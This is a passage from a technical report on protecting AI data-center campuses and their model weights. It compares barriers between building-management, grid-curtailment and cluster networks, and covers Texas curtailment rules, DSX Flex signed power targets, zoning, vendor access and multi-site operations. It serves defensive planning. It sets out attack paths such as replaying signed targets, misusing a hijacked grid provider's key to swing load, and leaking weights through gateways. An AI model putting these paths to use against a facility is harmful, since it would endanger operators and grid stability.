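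|---|---|---|---|
| Direct client on the head node | Probably well under a second | None | The most privileged machine processes messages from the BMS |
| Broker in an intermediate zone, with a minimal relay | Slightly slower | New kinds of message need manual approval | An attacker has to get past or take over the relay |
| Paired one-way gateways | Probably under a second | Ordinary two-way connections and delivery receipts | Harmful messages can still cross in either direction |
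| Hardwired contacts for leak shutdown | A fraction of a second for the signal | All readings and temperature requests | On/off signals only |

The direct client is the design in Mission Control's instructions. It is the easiest to install and support, and it may be acceptable on a cluster that holds no valuable weights. On a campus that has to withstand a patient intruder in its BMS, it relies too much on one piece of client software.

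An intermediate zone is a buffer network where traffic has to stop and be checked. In this design the BMS connects to a broker in the zone, and a small relay program on a separate machine reads the messages. The relay keeps a list of permitted topics, checks that each value is a number within a sensible range, and writes a new message for the cluster, never forwarding the original. From the cluster to the BMS, it needs to carry only the tray alarm, the two isolation requests, the heartbeat and perhaps a coolant temperature.

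The relay is worth having only if it stays simple enough for someone to review all its code. It would also be better to keep the MQTT client off the head nodes entirely. NVIDIA's manual lists a file, a pipe and a web address as other possible sources of BMS data, so the relay might be able to deliver checked readings as a plain file. The operator would have to confirm with NVIDIA that leak response still works when readings arrive this way.

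Small errors can make a strict relay block valid messages. An example topic in NVIDIA's specification spells "Request" as "Reqeust". If one contractor copied the misspelling and another corrected it, the relay would discard every request to close a rack's coolant valves. Staff therefore have to test each permitted message, including those the site may not send for years.

Paired one-way gateways use separate hardware for each direction, one for readings and one for requests. MQTT needs a two-way connection, so each gateway needs a program at both ends to unpack and rebuild the messages. An intruder couldn't open an ordinary login session through either gateway, which rules out many routine attacks. But the pair still carries data both ways and the hardware doesn't check content, so an attacker who got malicious code through the first gateway might receive answers through the second. This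 design therefore needs the same filtering as the relay and costs more.

Neither gateway in the pair can return a delivery receipt, so the sender has to repeat important messages. DSX Exchange has a similar problem even on an ordinary network, because its value messages use MQTT's lowest delivery level, which has no receipts. If an isolation request were lost and the application repeated it only on the standard schedule, the BMS might not receive it for 100 seconds. Repeating an active request every second would be easy and would add almost no traffic.

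Hardwired contacts are the simplest design. A pair of wires runs from a relay output on the cluster side to an input on the BMS or breaker controller, and the cluster opens or closes the circuit to signal "isolate this rack". (This relay is an electrical switch, unlike the relay program in the intermediate zone.) The signal arrives almost immediately, though a motorized valve may take several seconds or more to close. The wires carry no message to parse, so an intruder can't use a software flaw to cross them, but a compromised cluster could still shut racks down.

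The module that drives the contacts is usually networked, and it should connect to a network only on the cluster side. Otherwise it would become the network path between the two systems that the wires were meant to replace. The other difficulty is cost, because a hall with 500 racks needs 500 circuits, or 1,000 if power and coolant have separate signals. One circuit per row would be cheaper, but then a leak in one rack would stop every rack in the row.

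The designs can also be combined. Hardwired contacts can carry the shutdown requests to the BMS, and a single one-way gateway with a filter can carry readings to the cluster. DPS would still receive its power readings and NICo its leak events, so a campus could keep the power management that NVIDIA promotes. The main loss would be automatic coolant temperature requests, which is a small loss where model weights are valuable enough to attract state attackers. The BMS could still adjust the temperature from its own measurements of coolant flow and heat, but it would respond only after heat reached the coolant.

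## Grid telemetry and curtailment links

A campus also exchanges data with the utility that delivers its power and with the grid operator that balances supply and demand across the region. NVIDIA's event bus can carry a grid company's order to the software that schedules computing jobs. That would give an outside company's computers a path toward the cluster, so a campus should know whether any rule requires such a path.

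### Metering, telemetry, instructions and disconnection

What people call "the grid link" usually combines four functions, which need very different connections.

| Function | Who sends it | What receives it | How fast it has to work | Contact with the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | The campus's billing meter | The utility's or grid operator's billing system | Hours or days are fine | None |
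| Real-time telemetry | A remote terminal unit (RTU) or relay in the substation | The grid operator's control room, often through an intermediary | A new reading every few seconds | None |
| Instruction to reduce load | The grid operator, through a utility or market intermediary | The campus control room or its software | Often 10 or 30 minutes in Texas | Only if the campus obeys by slowing or stopping its computing |
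| Remote disconnection | The utility | A breaker controller in the substation | A fraction of a second after the command | None |

A meter at the point of interconnection measures everything the campus draws, so neither billing nor telemetry needs data from a server. The RTU should have its own communication line and no cable to the facility network. Intruders in Poland reached a heating plant through a grid operator's private cellular network, so the campus shouldn't trust the grid company's line any more than it trusts a vendor's modem.

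When a campus receives an instruction to draw less power from the grid, it chooses how to comply. It can slow its computing or keep computing on batteries or generators, and the grid operator sees the same drop at the meter either way.

### What Texas requires

Texas Senate Bill 6 (*S.B. No. 6*) became law in June 2025 and applies mainly to sites that draw 75 MW or more. The Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, are still working out how to apply parts of it. The table covers the law's four curtailment powers and a separate ERCOT arrangement for controllable loads.

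| Which sites | Who gives the order | Time allowed | What the site has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loads sharing a connection with an existing power plant | ERCOT | 30 minutes | Be able to stop drawing grid power entirely |
| Large loads with backup generation for at least half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility | "Reasonable notice" | Run the backup generation or reduce load |
| Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025, with some exceptions | The utility | Set by the utility's procedure | Have equipment that lets the utility cut the load in an emergency |
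| Large loads that sell reductions through a planned reliability service | ERCOT | At least 24 hours' notice | Stay curtailed until the emergency ends or the load can safely return |
| Provisional controllable loads | ERCOT | Continuous | Follow dispatch instructions at all times |

The 30-minute requirement is the most developed. In April, the Texas Register (2026) published the commission's rule for sites that share a connection with a power plant. By the end of May the commission had approved two such sites, a 265 MW data center beside a wind farm and a 760 MW one beside a gas plant, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). Both can comply by switching to backup generation.

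In July the commission approved another data center, of 260 MW, behind the same wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the dispute. The developers argued that the two data centers shouldn't have to cut their combined load by about twice what the wind farm could produce, and that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission rejected both arguments. It treated the hardware risk as a commercial trade-off the developers had accepted for a faster connection, but it asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The trade publication Construction Dive adds that the site has to disconnect with a physical breaker if necessary. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff have recommended the same 30-minute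 cutoff for an Amazon data center at a nuclear plant, and that a decision is due by December 12, 2026.

The law requires utilities to arrange for "any necessary equipment or technology" before a transmission-voltage customer connects. Slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) call this "remote curtailment equipment". A utility could cut the load with a breaker it controls, and nothing in the law's wording requires it to connect to a customer's servers.

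Provisional controllable loads are the hardest case. Under a connection process called Batch Zero, these sites can draw more than their guaranteed amount of power if they follow ERCOT's dispatch at all times, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). ERCOT normally recalculates dispatch every five minutes, which is too often for a person to enter each change by hand. A large battery could still follow the instructions while the servers ran steadily, until the battery ran out. Batch Zero has been on hold since August. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause.

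### How ERCOT sends an order

ERCOT has built a control room tool called the Large Load Curtailment Manager (LLCM), described in *New Market Facing Functionalities* (Hartmann and Badri, 2026). An operator loads the list of eligible sites, picks a group, and enters the number of megawatts to cut, the lead time and the end time. The tool then selects sites in random order and sends an instruction to the company responsible for each one in XML, a text format that software can read. ERCOT planned to have the first version running by the end of June 2026 for sites that share a connection with a power plant, and to add sites with large backup generation later that year.

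*ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) notes that every load in ERCOT's market programs has to participate through a Qualified Scheduling Entity (QSE), a company that deals with ERCOT on its customers' behalf. A QSE can receive the XML instruction on its own computers and phone the campus, so the instruction doesn't have to go straight there. Thirty minutes is enough time for a person to read it, check it and act on it.

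When the grid is tight, ERCOT posts a public notice telling affected sites to prepare, another when it orders them to cut load, and a third when they may resume. A campus that receives an order can check for a matching notice and call its QSE on a known number. It can't judge the order by whether it was due to be selected, because the tool selects sites at random.

Some of ERCOT's paid programs are faster. Sites in its emergency response service agree to respond within 10 or 30 minutes. Other sites use under-frequency relays, which measure the grid's frequency on site and disconnect load without any message when it drops to a set level. Fully controllable loads take direct dispatch from ERCOT and must supply real-time telemetry. Under the commission's standard conditions, data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant can't join any of these programs.

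These procedures may still change. The agenda for an October 6 workshop, ERCOT's *SB6 Large Load Curtailment* (2026), lists "curtailment blocks", the sequence of curtailments, the LLCM and draft changes to the market rules. In the workshop notice, *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026), ERCOT sought comments before formally filing those changes. ERCOT is also testing a messaging tool to replace many of its phone calls to utilities and QSEs, but doesn't plan to rely on it until the second quarter of 2027. A campus that builds its processes around a phone call and a checked form will have less to redo than one that connects ERCOT's current message format to its scheduler.

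### Sudden load losses and NERC's alert

Grid operators also worry about data centers that reduce their load without being asked. On July 10, 2024, a line fault in the eastern United States caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW automatically switched to backup power. The grid suddenly had too much generation, so its frequency and voltage rose. According to NERC's review, some of the equipment counted the dips and switched over after the third dip within a minute, and staff then had to reconnect it by hand.

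No attacker was involved, but someone who could change the same settings on UPS units across several campuses might be able to make an ordinary fault much worse. UPS settings therefore affect the grid as well as the servers. The campus should restrict who can change them and keep an approved copy to check them against.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on May 4, responds to this risk. It is a Level 3 alert with seven actions for the companies that plan and run the grid:

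1. Collect detailed data on each computational load, including its UPS and protection settings and whether it does AI training.
2. Study how much of this load an area can support, and what would happen if a large part of it disappeared.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its power equipment or switches to a very different use.
4. Test a new site before and after it connects, including the readings it shares with grid control systems.
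5. Find and fix grid-side problems that could make sites drop off during ordinary faults, and work with customers on their own equipment.
6. Install fault recorders at these sites, or get access to the customer's recorders.
7. Set up communication with the sites, and send instructions by voice, control system or another platform.

The companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. NERC says the actions themselves are not mandatory and carry no penalties. The alert isn't addressed to data center owners, but it may affect them through their connection agreements.

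Only the fault recorders and the instructions need a lasting communication link. The transmission owner can install its own fault recorder on its side of the substation, without using the campus's power monitoring system. NERC accepts voice for the instructions, so a control room with a reliable phone can meet that action.

Texas has gone further on load losses. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's Public Utility Commission approved rules in July on how data centers must behave during voltage and frequency disturbances. Large power users argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that lawsuits were possible. Whatever the outcome, a site rides through a disturbance using settings in its own equipment, so it doesn't need to receive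 messages from the grid.

### FERC, and the reach of cyber security standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most interstate electricity markets but has little authority over ERCOT's. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large loads or propose changes. One of FERC's concerns was flexible service for customers that can reduce their use on request. All six operators have filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ on curtailment, so one curtailment link may not suit all of a company's campuses if they are in different regions.

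None of this is a cyber security rule for the campus. NERC's mandatory cyber security rules, the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, cover only companies registered in certain categories, such as transmission owners and generator operators. A campus that only buys power is outside those categories, so the standards probably don't bind it today.

NERC is working on a new category, the "computational load entity". Its current draft covers sites of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kilovolts or more, with more than 1 MW of IT equipment. That would include every large AI campus. But the cyber security standards wouldn't automatically apply to registered entities, because each standard lists the categories it covers and NERC would have to add the new one.

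A campus with large generators may already have to register as their owner or operator, and the CIP standards could then cover the generators' controls. These standards exist to keep the grid running, so a campus could comply fully and still leave the route to its head nodes open.

### A software-driven curtailment through DSX Flex

DSX Flex is NVIDIA's set of message formats for grid events, carried over MQTT. NVIDIA's *DSX Flex 1.7.0* defines the messages, and NVIDIA's *Managing Power Constraints* explains how DPS, the power management software described earlier, handles the same kind of order. Together they suggest this sequence:

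1. A grid service provider, which is a software company connected to the utility or energy market, receives a request for a reduction. It works out a load target, meaning the most power the campus may draw from each of its electrical feeds between two times.
2. The provider signs the target and publishes it to the message broker. NVIDIA calls this message "fire-and-forget", because the provider doesn't wait for a direct reply.
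3. The power agent, a program on the campus side, verifies the signature and accepts the target.
4. Power management software lowers the power of running jobs that allow it. DPS's current strategy, "best effort", doesn't end any jobs, so it may miss a very low target. Pausing or stopping jobs would require the scheduler or a person.
5. The power agent reports whether the campus is meeting the target and whether power is still changing, as NVIDIA's *Publish Power State Status* describes. If the campus exceeds the target, the agent sends an alert, and another program reports what it did to enforce the limit.

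According to NVIDIA's instructions, a target of zero megawatts in DPS means "return to the default limit". If an integrator translated a Texas order to stop drawing power entirely into a target of zero, DPS could restore the campus's full power during an emergency. Even with a different target, best effort couldn't bring the load to zero without ending jobs, so the campus would need generators, batteries or a breaker to comply.

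Operators could also set the wrong limit with NVIDIA's sample program, which assigns the same target to every feed. With four feeds, entering 5 MW would allow the campus 20 MW in total. That is correct if 5 MW is the limit for each feed, but not if it is the limit for the whole campus.

When two targets overlap, DPS follows the newer one. In NVIDIA's example, a 6 MW limit applies from 4 to 7 p.m., and a newer target of 8 MW replaces it from 5 to 6 p.m. The next example contradicts the rule because it adds a 5 MW target from 6 to 7 p.m. but gives 6 MW as the result. Staff should test this case before they rely on it.

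### What the signature proves

In DSX Flex, clients connect to the broker over TLS and identify themselves with a certificate or an access token. The provider also signs the target with a private key, so the power agent can detect a change even if an intruder has taken over the broker. This improves on the protection for the BMS messages described earlier, where NVIDIA relies on certificates and topic permissions.

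Signing a message doesn't hide its contents, so anyone who handles it can decode the target, even though NVIDIA says the broker "never sees verified plaintext". The signature also covers only the payload, not the sender's name, the time or the message number, so someone with access to the topic might be able to put an old signed target in a new message. The power agent should check that the signing key belongs to the named sender, and should reject any target that has expired or that it has already processed. It can reliably reject such targets only if the payload itself contains the times and an identifier.

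A signature also can't show that the grid needs the reduction. If an intruder controls the grid service provider's systems and can use its key, every order they send will have a valid signature.

Such an intruder could slow a training run for hours by setting a low limit. During a real emergency, they could send a newer, higher target, and the campus would break its obligations even though its software behaved as designed. They could also raise and lower the limit repeatedly. If one provider served several campuses, this could make their power use rise and fall together, causing the kind of disturbance that worries NERC.

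None of these orders would reveal the weights. To get them, the intruder would need to exploit a flaw in the program that processes the orders, as with readings from the BMS. This is another reason to keep that program off the head nodes.

A campus that uses DSX Flex can reduce the damage by placing a relay program in an intermediate zone, as with leak messages. The relay would pass on only a limit, a start time, an end time and the name of a feed. It should reject a limit below what the running jobs can tolerate and allow only a few changes per hour. During a curtailment, the strictest target should apply, and only a person should be able to raise the limit early. The last rule differs from DPS's behavior, so the relay would have to apply it before passing the target to DPS.

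### Emerald AI's trial in Phoenix

Some evidence suggests that software can hold a power target without much harm to users. In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its scheduling software on 256 GPUs at a commercial cloud data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The software sorted jobs by how much slowdown their users would accept, then slowed or paused the more flexible ones. According to the company and its partners, the software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand while keeping every job within its agreed limits.

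The trial's results on flexibility are encouraging, but it was small. A cluster of 256 GPUs draws a few hundred kilowatts at most, so a 200 MW reduction would be thousands of times larger than the trial's. The trial also ran a representative mix of jobs, some of which could wait. A campus running a single training job has less to rearrange, because its servers work in step and slowing some can slow them all. The trial also didn't test whether an intruder could misuse the link.

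### A 200 MW reduction at a 1 GW campus

Suppose a campus drawing 1,000 MW has to reduce its grid consumption by 200 MW for three hours, and cooling demand falls in proportion, so server power also has to fall by a fifth. One campus-hour is the computing that the whole campus does in an hour at full power. The response times are rough engineering estimates, which staff should replace with measurements.

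| Method | Time to take effect | Computing lost | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSX Flex | Seconds to minutes | Up to 0.6 campus-hours | Grid service provider to broker to power management in the cluster |
| Operator enters a power cap | 5 to 15 minutes | Up to 0.6 campus-hours | A phone or separate screen for the order |
| Batteries | About a second | None | Control room to battery controls |
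| Generators | Ten seconds to a few minutes | None | Control room to generator controls |
| Breaker, without long-lasting backup | Under a tenth of a second | 0.6 to about 1.5 campus-hours | Utility or control room to breaker |

Cutting power by a fifth for three hours would lose at most 0.6 campus-hours of computing. Software or a manual cap might lose less, because a slight cut in a processor's power usually slows it by a smaller percentage. Both methods lose about the same amount of computing, so the automatic link mainly saves staff time and a few minutes of delay. Ten such events a year would lose at most six campus-hours, or less than 0.1% of the year's computing.

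Batteries avoid the loss but have to supply 600 megawatt-hours. UPS batteries that can carry 200 MW for five minutes hold only about 17 megawatt-hours, and draining them for the grid would leave the servers unprotected. The campus would need a separate battery plant and would have to recharge it after the event.

Generators can run for the full three hours if they have fuel. The campus would need 80 generators of 2.5 MW each, and diesel units would burn about 160,000 liters in that time. Air pollution permits may limit how often they can run. Under Senate Bill 6, an order to use backup generation doesn't authorize a breach of emissions limits.

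Opening a breaker, the crudest option, relieves the grid at once, while the UPS carries the disconnected servers for a few minutes. If those servers run separate jobs that staff can save in time, the loss is close to 0.6 campus-hours. If one training job uses the whole campus, it may have to stop and restart without those servers. A half-hour restart, two and a half hours at 80% and another half-hour restart to bring the servers back would each lose 0.5 campus-hours, for a total of 1.5.

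If ordered to stop drawing grid power entirely, the campus would have to replace or shed all 1,000 MW. Running on batteries for three hours would take 3,000 MWh, so most sites would need generators or a controlled shutdown. Thirty minutes should be enough for staff who have practiced a shutdown to save the state of the training jobs and switch off the servers.

A campus can also combine methods to meet the 200 MW order. A battery plant could respond within a second and supply the 200 MW for 15 minutes while an operator checked the order against ERCOT's public notice, phoned the QSE and entered the cap. That would take 50 megawatt-hours of storage, a twelfth of what the full three hours would need, and no message from the grid would enter the cluster.

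## Separating the facility network from the weight-bearing network

By this stage the staff have a map of the connections and some idea of who might use them. They now have to remove unnecessary connections before choosing a barrier for each one that remains, because a team that starts by buying firewalls can end up guarding connections it should have removed.

Most official guidance treats OT as the side to protect and the office network as the source of danger. An AI campus has something to protect on both sides, so some of the standard advice changes.

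### Zones and conduits

The usual design method comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. Under IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the part of the series on system design, the designer defines the system, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each, and documents the requirements. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* explains that designers use a rough risk assessment to draw the zones, then a detailed one to set the target levels. The series doesn't prescribe a way to assess risk, so two competent teams could draw different zones for the same campus.

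Target security levels run from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. A campus that expects state attackers needs level 4 around its weights. The air conditioning system in its office block may need only level 2, provided that an intruder in that system can't reach anything more important.

Equipment belongs in the same zone if losing control of it would have similar consequences. Industrial guidance mostly measures these in injuries and lost production. In an example in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the managers of a power plant judge that a leak of sensor readings would do no harm, while false or missing readings could do a lot. The same judgment about a campus BMS would be right about the temperatures but would overlook the server, which could be an intruder's last stop before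 a head node. Each device therefore needs two ratings, one for the power or cooling an intruder could stop with it and one for the machines they could attack from it. (NIST began revising the guide in January, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), and NIST expected to release a draft later in the year.)

Zones inside the facility network mainly limit outages. Cisco (2026) suggests grouping power equipment by substation or power train, and cooling equipment by plant, loop or data hall. If a hall has two independent power trains, putting the controllers for both in one zone would let one intruder stop both, and the campus would lose much of the redundancy the second train was meant to provide.

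### Removing flows

The next step is to list every flow that anyone wants between zones, starting from the connection map. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, including CISA, recommend a written business case for each flow. It covers why the connection is necessary, what benefit it brings, which risks are acceptable, what an attacker could do with it, what new dependencies it creates, and which senior person owns the risk.

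Staff can test whether a data flow is necessary by asking what would go wrong if they disconnected it for a month. Often somebody would just miss a report, and a monthly file would serve as well. A rooftop weather station can replace an internet feed that adjusts the chillers. Some flows, such as a generator maker's diagnostic link, matter for only a few hours a year, and staff can connect them when needed.

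For each remaining flow, staff should add the exact permitted readings or commands to its map entry. NIST advises that firewalls permit connections only between adjacent zones, so that an office computer can't contact a pump controller directly. It also suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones, which matters here because a thief has to get the weights out.

The NCSC wants every connection across the OT boundary to start on the OT side, because the facility network then needs no open ports for outsiders to attack. On an AI campus, the weight-bearing network needs the same protection, so neither network should accept a connection from the other. If they must exchange data, both should connect outward to a server in an intermediate zone.

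### Four barriers compared

| Barrier | What it stops | What it breaks | How it fails | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLANs and firewall rules | Traffic that the rules don't list | Very little | A wrong setting, a stolen administrator password or a flaw in the device | Lowest, mostly staff time |
| Separate switches and fiber | Attacks through shared network equipment | Shared tools and services | Someone connects a machine or cable to both networks | Equipment, cabling and a second network to maintain |
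| Intermediate zone with protocol translation | Direct connections and messages in unapproved formats | Live sessions, and new message types until someone approves them | A flaw in the translator, or too many exceptions | Servers and continuing engineering work |
| One-way gateway | All traffic in the reverse direction | Replies, commands and remote login | Harmful content travels in the permitted direction, or another path goes around it | Special hardware, with software at both ends |

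#### VLANs and firewall rules

The Ethernet network in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, uses logical separation. Ordinary cluster traffic and out-of-band management traffic (used to control machines even when their main systems are down) share one physical network, and software settings keep them apart. Any dedicated storage and compute networks are separate from this shared network.

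A second guide with the same title, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, has the customer attach the BMS link at the "customer edge", where the cluster meets the customer's own network. By default, the cluster also advertises routes to its out-of-band network there, so the routers where the BMS connects have routes to management equipment. A customer's firewall may well block traffic on these routes, but a mistake in that firewall could expose a great deal of management equipment. The operator should ask NVIDIA or the integrator whether the out-of-band routes are necessary at the customer edge, and remove them if not.

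CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that people can misconfigure VLANs and bridge air gaps, so both need ongoing checks. Firewalls and VLANs are a reasonable choice between two cooling zones, where a failure might disable part of a hall, but they are too weak to be the only barrier protecting the weights.

#### Separate switches and fiber

*CI Fortify* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with CISA, the FBI and others, sets a strict standard for physical separation. The two networks may not share any active equipment, including switches, routers, multiplexers and computers. For long distances, the standard allows dedicated fiber pairs inside a cable that also carries other traffic, and even dedicated wavelengths of light on a shared system. A campus can therefore run both networks through the same ducts and cables, which saves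 a lot of digging.

Separate switches ensure that data can cross between the two networks only at the points the designers chose. They can't filter the traffic that the campus still needs to send through those points, so the points need one of the other barriers.

#### An intermediate zone with protocol translation

This arrangement does more than the relay program described for leak messages, because the machine in the intermediate zone also changes the protocol. The NCSC recommends keeping Modbus and similar protocols inside the facility network and sending data out over a more modern protocol, such as MQTT with encryption. It suggests copying the facility's historian, a database of past readings, to a second historian in the intermediate zone, so that other systems query only the copy.

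The translator has to check each message as the relay does, and also check any data encoded inside a field, since a harmless-looking string of letters may decode into something else. If it has to decrypt traffic to do this, it becomes a valuable target itself. The cluster team should control the translator that guards the weights, so that an intruder with a facility administrator's password can't change its rules.

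#### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway is the only one of the four barriers that no password or setting can reverse, but it does not stop malicious readings that travel in the permitted direction. The NCSC stresses that such a gateway guarantees only the direction of data flow.

The NCSC also calls it an "anti-pattern" to pair two gateways, one in each direction, and rely on software on the trusted side to process what comes in. For two-way exchange it prefers a cross-domain solution, which checks the structure of untrusted messages in hardware before any software reads them. The paired gateways considered earlier for the BMS link depend on filtering software, so this guidance counts against them.

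#### Cost

Neither these government guides nor NVIDIA's designs give prices, so the ranking in the table is a judgment. Suppose that physical separation requires 300 extra industrial switches at $5,000 each and $3.5 million of fiber and labor. The total of $5 million would be 0.05% of the price of a $10 billion campus. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the initial cost is a weak reason not to separate the networks on a new site. Staffing a second network is a bigger commitment, and adding one to a working campus would cost more because of the outages and night shifts.

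### Shared accounts, servers and rack equipment

Two networks can look separate on a network diagram even when the same password gives access to both. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the services that tend to connect operational technology (OT) to other systems, and IT departments combine most of them for good reasons, such as saving money and work.

**Administrator accounts.** CISA advises against any direct connection between the systems that manage IT and OT identities. If the OT side uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, CISA prefers a completely separate installation (a "forest"). It notes that groups such as Volt Typhoon steal Active Directory credentials, and that shared credentials can help them move from IT into OT. On an AI campus, an intruder could use the same credentials to move from the BMS into the cluster. Anyone who works on both networks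 needs two accounts, each with its own password and hardware key.

**Management workstations.** Under the NCSC's "browse down" principle, administrators should manage a system only from a computer at least as trustworthy as the system itself. An engineer who uses one laptop for chillers in the morning and head nodes in the afternoon breaks this rule, even if the laptop is never connected to both at once. Malware that the laptop picks up from a chiller controller can still spread to the head nodes when the engineer connects to them later.

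**Virtualization hosts.** A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into many virtual machines and controls them all. If the BMS and a cluster administration tool run on the same host, an intruder who takes over the hypervisor controls both. Shared storage creates a similar problem. The facility network needs its own hosts and disks, which cost little because building software needs little computing power.

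A backup server can usually read most of the machines it protects and write to them during a restore. One that stores copies of the weights is part of the weight-bearing network, even if the network diagram places it elsewhere. The facility network should have a separate backup server, plus an offline copy of the controllers' programs and settings.

**Monitoring servers.** A security team can monitor both networks on one screen from a separate zone that receives logs from each through a one-way gateway and can't send commands to either. CISA recommends one-way gateways for moving logs out of OT. The gateway from the cluster needs tight limits on speed and format because weights could also leave through it. Many monitoring products install an agent that accepts instructions from a central server, and using one such server for both networks would undo the separation.

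**Time servers.** Relays and servers need accurate clocks so that engineers can put events in order after a fault. Each network can have its own satellite clock. A single clock with a port on each network would be a possible path between them, and using the rest of the company's time servers would add another unnecessary connection. Attackers can jam or fake satellite signals, so each clock should be able to keep good time for days without them.

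Certificates need the same care. If one server issues certificates for both networks, an intruder who controls it can impersonate equipment on either.

#### PDUs and CDUs with two network connections

Rack equipment is harder to separate because both teams have a legitimate interest in it. NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* puts PDUs on the cluster's out-of-band network, in an address block next to the one for the control plane nodes, including the head nodes. Cisco instead recommends separating PDUs and other data hall equipment from both production and out-of-band networks. If PDUs are on the out-of-band network and facility staff also connect them to their power monitoring server, each of the thousands of PDUs on a large campus becomes a possible bridge between the facility and cluster networks.

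The safest rule is to connect each device to only one network. PDUs can sit on the facility network, with the cluster receiving their readings through the filtered crossing. The cluster manager can then no longer switch PDU outlets, though it can still turn off trays and power shelves. Or the cluster team can own the PDUs, and the facility team can take its readings from meters farther upstream. The facility team then gets less detail, but the cluster manager keeps its functions. Either arrangement works if staff physically block the unused ports and treat any second cable as a fault.

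A CDU has to stay on the facility network because it cools the racks and works with the building's pumps. Some CDUs also have a port for a server management system, and that port should stay empty. Under the Australian guidance, nobody should be able to control UPS units or generators from a less critical network.

### Vendor remote access

Manufacturers have sensible reasons to want remote access. They may have only a few specialists for each model, and a specialist can often diagnose a fault remotely in minutes, while a site visit would take days. Continuous readings from many customers also help manufacturers notice when a part wears out early. Some contracts make monitoring a condition of the warranty. The campus also benefits from faster repairs, since a chiller that stays broken over a hot weekend can cost far more than a service call.

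Most of these benefits don't require a permanent connection that can change settings. A one-way feed can supply the continuous readings. For repairs, CISA and the NCSC both recommend a jump host, a hardened computer in an intermediate zone through which every remote user has to pass. The NCSC prefers one shared route to a separate VPN for each vendor, because staff can maintain it properly and close it to one vendor without affecting the rest. A session could work like this:

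1. The vendor asks for access to one named machine and gives a reason.
2. A facility operator checks the request by calling a known number, then approves a fixed period, such as two hours.
3. The engineer logs in to the jump host with an individual account and multi-factor authentication.
4. The jump host opens a screen session to that machine alone. It blocks file transfers and copying between the two computers.
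5. The operator watches and can cut the connection. The system records the session and sends the recording to storage that the vendor can't reach.
6. Access ends automatically when the time is up.

If the engineer has to load new firmware, the file should arrive separately. Staff can check its signature and scan it, then test it on one unit before the vendor installs it elsewhere. CISA gives similar advice for USB drives, which are a common way into isolated equipment.

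These controls limit what an intruder can do with a vendor's stolen login, but they don't make the vendor trustworthy. An engineer with permission to reprogram a chiller can reprogram it badly while the operator watches, and few operators could tell. The design can keep the damage to one chiller, but only if the jump host and the firewall in front of the weights are separate devices. At the Polish wind farms, one device served as both jump host and firewall.

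Some machines shouldn't accept remote sessions at all, including the BMS server, the equipment that forms the boundary, and anything that sends data to the cluster. For these, a vendor's engineer can come to the site and use a campus-owned laptop, or talk a staff member through the work by phone. The contract should specify how quickly an engineer must arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that many operators would compete for the same vendors in a crisis, so the campus should also keep spare parts and train its own staff in common repairs.

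Emergency access also needs to be planned, or people will improvise it. The NCSC accepts "break-glass" accounts, which bypass normal controls, for safety incidents but not for routine access, provided that each use sets off the security team's most serious alarm.

### One operations center for several campuses

A company with several campuses may want one team to watch all of them from a single center, especially at night. This takes fewer staff and lets experienced people see unusual problems at any campus. But if the center can log in to every building management system (BMS), it connects facility networks that were otherwise separate.

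Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of eight campuses has a 5% chance each year that an intruder gains control of its facility network. If the intrusions are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 34%. A center that lets an intruder move freely between campuses would be another target, and it would raise every campus's risk toward 34%, including that of the campus with the most valuable model.

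The NCSC advises companies with several sites to prepare for this by planning how to isolate the sites both individually and all at once. A better design makes such movement difficult. Each campus sends readings and alarms to the center through its own one-way gateway, so staff at the center can monitor every campus but can't change anything there. When something needs adjusting, they phone the operator on site. NIST recommends end-to-end encryption and authentication for traffic between sites. The Australian agency adds that a dedicated device should do the encryption, because it doesn't trust the encryption built into OT devices.

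If a company decides it can't staff every control room around the clock, the center can open a session to one campus at a time through that campus's jump host, under the same rules as a vendor. The campuses should have separate administrator accounts and no network path between them. On a campus that holds valuable weights, it would be better to pay for a night shift. Keeping two operators on every shift takes roughly ten people, a small cost for a site of this size.

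An outward gateway stops commands from coming in, but it can still carry stolen data out. The remedy is to limit its speed and accept only readings in a fixed format. A campus that sends 20,000 readings of 50 bytes each every ten seconds needs 0.8 megabits per second. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months and crowd out nearly all the readings. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need about two and a half years.

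### Running with the outside links cut

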